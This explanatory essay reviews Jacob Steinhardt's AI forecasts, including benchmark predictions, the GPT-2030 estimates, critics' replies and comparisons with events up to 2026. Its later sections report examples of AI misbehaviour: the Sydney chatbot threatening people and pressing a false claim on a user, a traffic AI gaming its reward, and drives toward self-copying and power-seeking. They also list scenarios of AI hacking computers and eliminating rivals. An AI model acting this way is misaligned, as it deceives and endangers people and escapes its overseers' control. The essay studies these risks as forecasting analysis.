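In the July 2022 review, Steinhardt invited researchers to "defend their honor" by recording predictions for the following year. He recorded his own that month and did much better. In June 2023 the best MATH score under the contest's rules was 69.6%, slightly lower than he had expected. It fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was higher than he had expected, at the 66th percentile.

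Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts, which forecasters do less often. He had correctly expected larger models to drive the gains on MMLU. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that future models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He acknowledged that two questions were a small sample.

Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again, even though Steinhardt had publicly called their median of 72.5% too low, pointing out that combining two existing systems should give 74.2%. One reader had skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's score months before its release. Others then argued about whether using such knowledge would help the forecast or betray the company that shared it. Forecasts of this kind can lag behind what is known inside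 AI companies because the people who know the answer can't use it.

Steinhardt then compared these results with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI and other global threats. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he used Metaculus's forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the actual outcome. On that basis, the AI experts looked more accurate than the superforecasters, and both groups looked too pessimistic about AI progress.

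The organisers' own report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, later confirmed this with real outcomes. It gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

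The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This slightly weakens Steinhardt's argument against relying on trends, although the rule benefited from questions about things that change slowly.

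By contrast, a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

By 2025 the large errors on benchmarks had mostly gone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of that year:

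| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Many participants also gave 80% credible intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, which is close to the 80% expected with good calibration and much better than in 2022. The participants had some luck with FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced a jump from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement predicted far too little progress, and those who answered afterwards predicted slightly too much.

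Forecasting errors in 2026 have again mostly been underestimates. On Planned Obsolescence in January, Cotra reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025, then predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March the estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), also on Planned Obsolescence.

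In August, Cotra reviewed ten less formal predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several AI systems had just earned perfect scores at the Olympiad. AI systems were still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra had also predicted a year-end score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 in November.

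Other forecasters had similar experiences. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who was surprised by one set of new models and then again by the next model. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of about 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

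Benchmark forecasts have been too low more often than too high since 2021, sometimes by a lot, but the error is too irregular to correct with a fixed adjustment. Anyone who had raised every 2025 forecast to make up for the underestimates in 2022 would have forecast SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath less accurately.

### From test scores to dates

Even a reliable bias in benchmark forecasts would not be enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive. The date also depends on how useful a high-scoring system is in practice, so people who agree about scores can still disagree about timelines by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median for human-level AI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued for multi-decade timelines. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks to measure progress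 towards human-level AI.

The 2025 survey offers a rough test of whether accurate benchmark forecasters favour early dates. Half the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They scored about the same on the AI research benchmarks as those who expected such machines later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* noted that the group's benchmark forecasts had been about right and that its median date was 2030, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. The similar scores of participants with later dates weaken that inference. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

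Experts can also be surprised by a benchmark without expecting human-level AI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the spring 2026 survey, the same panel whose year-end forecast was nearly met within weeks gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The survey used a demanding definition, which required a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

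Some forecasters use an explicit model to turn benchmark results into earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new benchmark data. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also used estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. These are more directly relevant than benchmark results, but they range from almost no speed-up to a factor of four.

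Evidence from outside the benchmarks is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But the largest forecasting error in the 2025 survey was an underestimate of revenue. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. People who distrust benchmarks therefore can't assume that practical effects will always lag behind the scores.

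In June 2023, Steinhardt had already tried to go beyond test scores by directly forecasting a future model's abilities in his essay on GPT-2030.

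## The GPT-2030 forecast and its critics

Steinhardt published "What will GPT-2030 look like?" on June 7, 2023. GPT-4 had recently surprised many people with its coding and writing, much as the MATH result had surprised him a year earlier, and he wanted to be surprised less often. He thought most people forecast by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He called this zeroth-order forecasting and expected it to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. His alternative, first-order forecasting, is to measure how fast something has been improving, extend that rate into the future, and adjust for anything likely to change it.

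The method is slightly at odds with Steinhardt's 2022 essays, which argued that trends in AI would break more and more often. He did say that further abilities would probably emerge, and he admitted that his ranges were probably too narrow because they covered only the main scenario he had in mind.

### The estimates

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He thought hacking would improve along with coding, and that a model could search a large codebase for weaknesses more patiently than a person can. He proposed a mathematics test precise enough to run, in which GPT-2030 and the mathematics faculty at UC San Diego would try to prove five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave GPT-2030 a 50% chance of proving more of them than the median faculty member, and in less than the median time. He was less confident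 about robotics, giving a general-purpose model a 40% chance of being able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own by 2030.

His other main estimates were numerical. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his forecast:

| Property | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed compared with a person | 5 times | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work the training run's computing could pay for | 1.8 million human-years | 0.4 to 10 million |
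| Learning across all copies | 2,500 human-equivalent years a day | none given |
| Work before needing a reset or direction | several human-equivalent days | none given |

Steinhardt compared GPT-2030's speed with the human rate of thought, which he took to be 380 words a minute. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute and the older GPT-3.5 about 1,200. After spending more than ten hours on data about model sizes and chips, he mostly concluded that he was very uncertain. He chose a forecast of five times human speed because going faster would bring diminishing practical benefits.

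The estimate of 1.8 million years comes from comparing the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used for training could therefore have produced about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thought, that is about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking.

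For 2030, Steinhardt projected a training run 33,000 times larger. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, the compute needed to run a model grows only with the square root of the compute used to train it. The amount of thinking a model could do with its training compute would therefore grow by √33,000, or about 180. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than the rule recommends, and correcting for this brings the total to roughly 2.5 million years. Because developers were running out of text to train on, Steinhardt replaced the factor of 180 with a central estimate of 100 and arrived at 1.8 million years. Multiplying out his numbers gives closer to 1.4 million, but the difference is trivial compared with his range.

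For the learning estimate, Steinhardt assumed a million copies running at human speed, each learning from its own interactions. The developer averages what they learn and applies it to every copy. In one day, the copies gain a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

Steinhardt expected this labour to have the most effect on tasks that suit a model's skills, need only data that is quick to collect, and can be either split into reliable steps or checked automatically. Mathematics research meets all three conditions. In machine learning, he expected GPT-2030 to run and write up experiments while graduate students and other researchers decided what to try and judged the results. Hacking also fits well, since a hacker can easily check whether an attack has worked.

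### The arithmetic

A developer can make each copy faster by spreading it over more chips, but this uses the chips less efficiently. Under Steinhardt's rule, making a model k² times faster cuts total output by a factor of k. Going from 5 to 125 times human speed is a 25-fold increase, so k is 5 and total output falls to a fifth.

He originally wrote that a company could replace 1.8 million copies at the lower speed with a fifth as many, 360,000, at the higher one. Tom Davidson, whose own 2023 estimates Steinhardt had cited, spotted the mistake, and a commenter passed it on. The fall in output is fivefold, but each remaining copy also uses up 25 times as much of that output. The number of copies therefore has to fall by a factor of 125:

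| | Copies | Speed of each | Human-years of work per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,800,000 | 5 times | 9 million |
| Steinhardt's faster version | 360,000 | 125 times | 45 million |
| Corrected version | 14,400 | 125 times | 1.8 million |

In the uncorrected version, speeding up the copies makes the same chips do five times as much work, instead of a fifth as much. Steinhardt thanked the commenter and said he had fixed it, but the Alignment Forum version kept the figure of 360,000. The correction doesn't undermine the wider forecast, because a company could still get a year's work out of each of 14,400 agents in three days, which is plenty for an urgent project.

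The essay's claim that GPT-2030 could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months has a similar weakness. That much work uses as much computing as the training run, so on the same chips it takes as long as training did. Running each copy faster doesn't change this, because fewer copies can then run at once. The claim holds if training takes 2.4 months or the company buys more chips. But Steinhardt allowed for training runs of up to 1.2 years in his learning estimate, and the work would then take six times as long.

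### Misalignment and faster AI research

One commenter praised the essay but thought it had a conspicuous gap because it discussed misuse and not misalignment. The commenter expected GPT-2030 to understand its own situation and, with suitable software around it, to pursue goals. If Steinhardt thought such a system would not be a powerful adversary of humanity, the commenter wanted to know why. Another reader objected that the comment's acronyms made the field more insular, and the commenter promised to try to do better.

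Steinhardt took up the subject that October in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, which discusses unwanted drives, or coherent patterns of behaviour that push towards an outcome nobody intended. A chatbot that invents a fact shows unwanted behaviour, but it has an unwanted drive if it then keeps trying to convince a sceptical user that the fact is true. His example was Sydney, a chatbot that tried to persuade a user that the year was 2022 when it was 2023, and that threatened people who might reveal its instructions.

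Steinhardt described two ways for drives to arise. A new ability can open up an unintended way to earn reward, as when the traffic AI learned to block the on-ramp. A model can also learn a useful skill in training that carries over badly, much as well-fed house cats still hunt birds. He expected training to limit most drives, because a drive that took over a model's behaviour would usually lower its score. He saw three exceptions: a drive that is useful almost everywhere may never need limiting, further training on a narrow task can remove a limit, and a rarely active drive may escape correction. A capable system with an unlimited drive would tend to seek power and resources, which help with almost any aim.

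Steinhardt adequately addresses misalignment, and his argument is more persuasive than the deceptive alignment thought experiment because it doesn't require a model with a secret goal. A model trained to carry out a cyberattack, for instance, might acquire a general drive to copy itself. He thought developers could probably deal with such drives if they worked hard at it, so he expected much of the danger to come from careless or malicious people.

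In November, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* added four scenarios:

- a model with a drive to gather information hacks into other computers to get more of it
- competing companies push their AI systems to be ever more ruthless, until one system eliminates its rivals
- a government's cyberattack produces a self-copying program that spreads to most of the world's devices
- terrorists use a stolen biology model to help create a deadly virus

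Steinhardt gave a probability between 3% and 20% that something like each scenario was possible. For one to happen, a capable enough system would also have to attempt it and succeed. He found the second and third scenarios the most plausible and the fourth the least.

The scenarios involve "GPT2030++", a stronger system than the one in the June forecast. It also has human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world, and Steinhardt's median date for it was 2035. He therefore accepted much of the commenter's concern but applied it to a later model. The time between the two systems depends on how soon planning catches up with coding, and five years was only his median guess.

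Steinhardt also checked the details with specialists, which made him somewhat less worried. Systems engineers told him that running a large model on hijacked consumer computers would be about a thousand times less efficient than using specialised chips. He calculated that a few thousand copies of the model would then need over ten times the computing power of the largest such network he thought plausible. Hacking smaller data centres seemed easier. Two biologists thought the virus scenario was probably infeasible as he described it, but that other virus scenarios could kill 1% to 10% of the world's population.

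Readers of the November post also had doubts. One didn't see why a model with hundreds of millions of users would acquire a dangerous drive from its exchanges with a single person. Another found it implausible that one agent could threaten the world, and thought people were more likely to willingly give AI systems economic power over several years, which the systems would then turn into political power. Steinhardt's second scenario partly resembles this.

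The same commenter who raised misalignment had a second objection, which neither follow-up addresses. The commenter argued that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a model from 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so systems with GPT-2030's abilities should arrive before 2030. Steinhardt had predicted faster machine learning research but did not adjust his dates for it. Another reader compared this to watching a fuse burn towards a bomb and preparing for a campfire. The omission is serious because Steinhardt's method includes adjusting forecasts for likely speed-ups.

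### Learning, hacking and the limits of transformers

Another reader thought the figure of 2,500 years of learning a day was misleading. People who study for years look for what they don't know, connect what they learn and follow a subject in depth. A model that learns from users' requests does none of this, and it may get the least practice where it is weakest, since people tend to ask for things they expect it to do well. Steinhardt had warned against picturing GPT-2030 as a sped-up human, but the phrase "human-equivalent years" encourages that picture. The figure is better understood as an amount of experience, some of it very repetitive.

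One commenter argued that AI would help defenders more than hackers. In the commenter's example, a defender spends 10 hours securing a system and an attacker who spends 100 hours looking for flaws has a chance. If AI raises those figures to 1,000 and 100,000 hours, the attacker's chances are much worse, even with a larger advantage in hours, because a system of fixed size has a limited number of flaws. Eventually the defender could prove mathematically that the software is secure.

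Others replied that finding a flaw is no help if nobody fixes it. They cited a study of 127 home routers, all of which had flaws and 46 of which had received no security update in the previous year. One suggested that AI might help attackers first and defenders later, and another wanted AI developers to give defenders early access. The optimistic argument seems right for software that a competent team maintains, but it is much weaker for old routers and phones. Steinhardt's warning about attacks on many targets at once applies best to these devices. In his October post he acknowledged that AI could improve cyberdefence.

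The most technical criticism came from a Twitter user called xuan, who doubted that transformers would ever be superhuman in the ways Steinhardt described. Xuan cited experiments in which transformers had learned shortcuts for multi-step problems instead of a general method. Xuan argued that more data would not necessarily help, because a big enough collection of shortcuts can fit any amount of data. But xuan accepted the forecasts that models would become faster and run in many copies.

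People answered that these results left out the tools and software that developers put around a model, that GPT-4 had kept improving anyway, and that language models in 2030 might not be transformers at all. xuan replied that a forecast relying on new designs should say so. The criticism was fair, because the essay extrapolated trends without separating the effect of size from the effect of better methods. But xuan's view has done badly as a prediction of AI's abilities. In 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems take many steps and are new each year.

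### Who used the forecast

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay and praised it for being concrete. In the list of posts by jsteinhardt, it has 185 points and 43 comments, far more than either follow-up. *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, the follow-up that answered the complaint about misalignment, has 40 points and no comments, so many readers who noticed the gap in the original probably never saw Steinhardt's answer.

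Steinhardt's figures were repeated more widely than the reasoning behind them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is 1.8 million years of work* took the forecasts as given and compared them with the work people do. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, while one of Steinhardt's years is continuous work, with no nights or weekends off. Doing 1.8 million such years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, which is more than all the world's software engineers and close to Germany's labour force. The post also calculated that 2,500 years of learning a day is about a third of the studying done by all the world's PhD students.

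These comparisons make the scale easier to grasp, but they also assume that the work takes 2.4 months. If it took 1.2 years, the equivalent workforce would still be very large, at between 6 and 7 million.

An AI safety textbook also quoted the learning estimate, and one reader was confused about how one copy could know something the others don't if the copies share knowledge by having identical weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). In Steinhardt's account, the copies differ only briefly. Each computes a change to the weights from its own experience, and then all the copies receive the average of those changes.

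Steinhardt meant the forecast to lead to an overall estimate of risk. In his November 2023 guide, *Forecasting AI (Overview)*, he promised to estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and to review other people's estimates. His post on the historical rate of catastrophes appeared on LessWrong that December, but his posts there up to March 2025 include neither the promised estimate nor the review.

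### The forecast against events up to 2026

AI has improved at mathematics faster than the forecasts Steinhardt cited. When he wrote, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal was 2028, about three years too late, and AI systems have since earned perfect scores. Olympiad problems are easier than the journal theorems in his test, but his forecast of superhuman mathematics by 2030 now looks cautious.

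Steinhardt's guess about autonomy is also coming true early, at least for software. Cotra expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at 100-hour tasks, which is over two working weeks. That figure measures the length of a task more than how long a model can run without direction, and a 50% success rate isn't reliable. Even so, his forecast of "several human-equivalent days" by 2030 was probably too low.

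The commenter who raised misalignment had expected autonomy to grow even more abruptly. The commenter thought that once a model could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task, it would very quickly learn to continue for weeks, months and then indefinitely. Another reader replied that people would still have to check in, because a model would lose track of what they wanted. It is not yet clear who was right, because the commenter's prediction depended on reliability across many kinds of task, and Cotra's estimate covers only software.

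The best evidence on hacking is AI's score on Cybench, which beat the median forecast for 2025 by 20 percentage points. However, a test score doesn't establish that a model is better than the best human hackers.

Thinking speed soon came close to the forecast. One reader reported that a later version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release and about 1,200 some time afterwards. By Steinhardt's measure of human thought, those rates are about 6 and 2.4 times human speed.

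The digital workforce Steinhardt forecast may also have become possible early. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* roughly estimates that companies like OpenAI already have the hardware to run about 7 million human-equivalent workers on tasks that current AI can do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Steinhardt's learning estimate implied about 1.5 million copies at human speed in 2030. The two calculations aren't strictly comparable, because he counted only the chips used to train one model, and Epoch's interval includes his figure. But a workforce of millions no longer requires much more hardware.

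Steinhardt's account of where this labour would be most useful has held up well. Redwood Research found that AI can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to verify, which is close to his third condition. The models Hong tested fell short on Epoch's own work, much of which cannot be checked automatically. Steinhardt's more specific prediction, that people would still be directing machine learning research in 2030, is much less certain because it depends on how quickly AI learns to choose and judge experiments.

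The Ferrari forecast has until 2030 to come true, and the GPT2030++ forecast has longer. Counting chips can't confirm the learning estimate, because the estimate also depends on a company continually updating its model from the experience of millions of copies.

The objection about AI research could explain why so much arrived early, but so could an ordinary underestimate, and Steinhardt had underestimated progress before. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how much AI already speeds up its own development, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of the speedup for programmers vary too widely to settle the question. If the lowest estimate is right, Steinhardt mostly misjudged the trend, but if the highest is right, his forecast left out one of its main causes.
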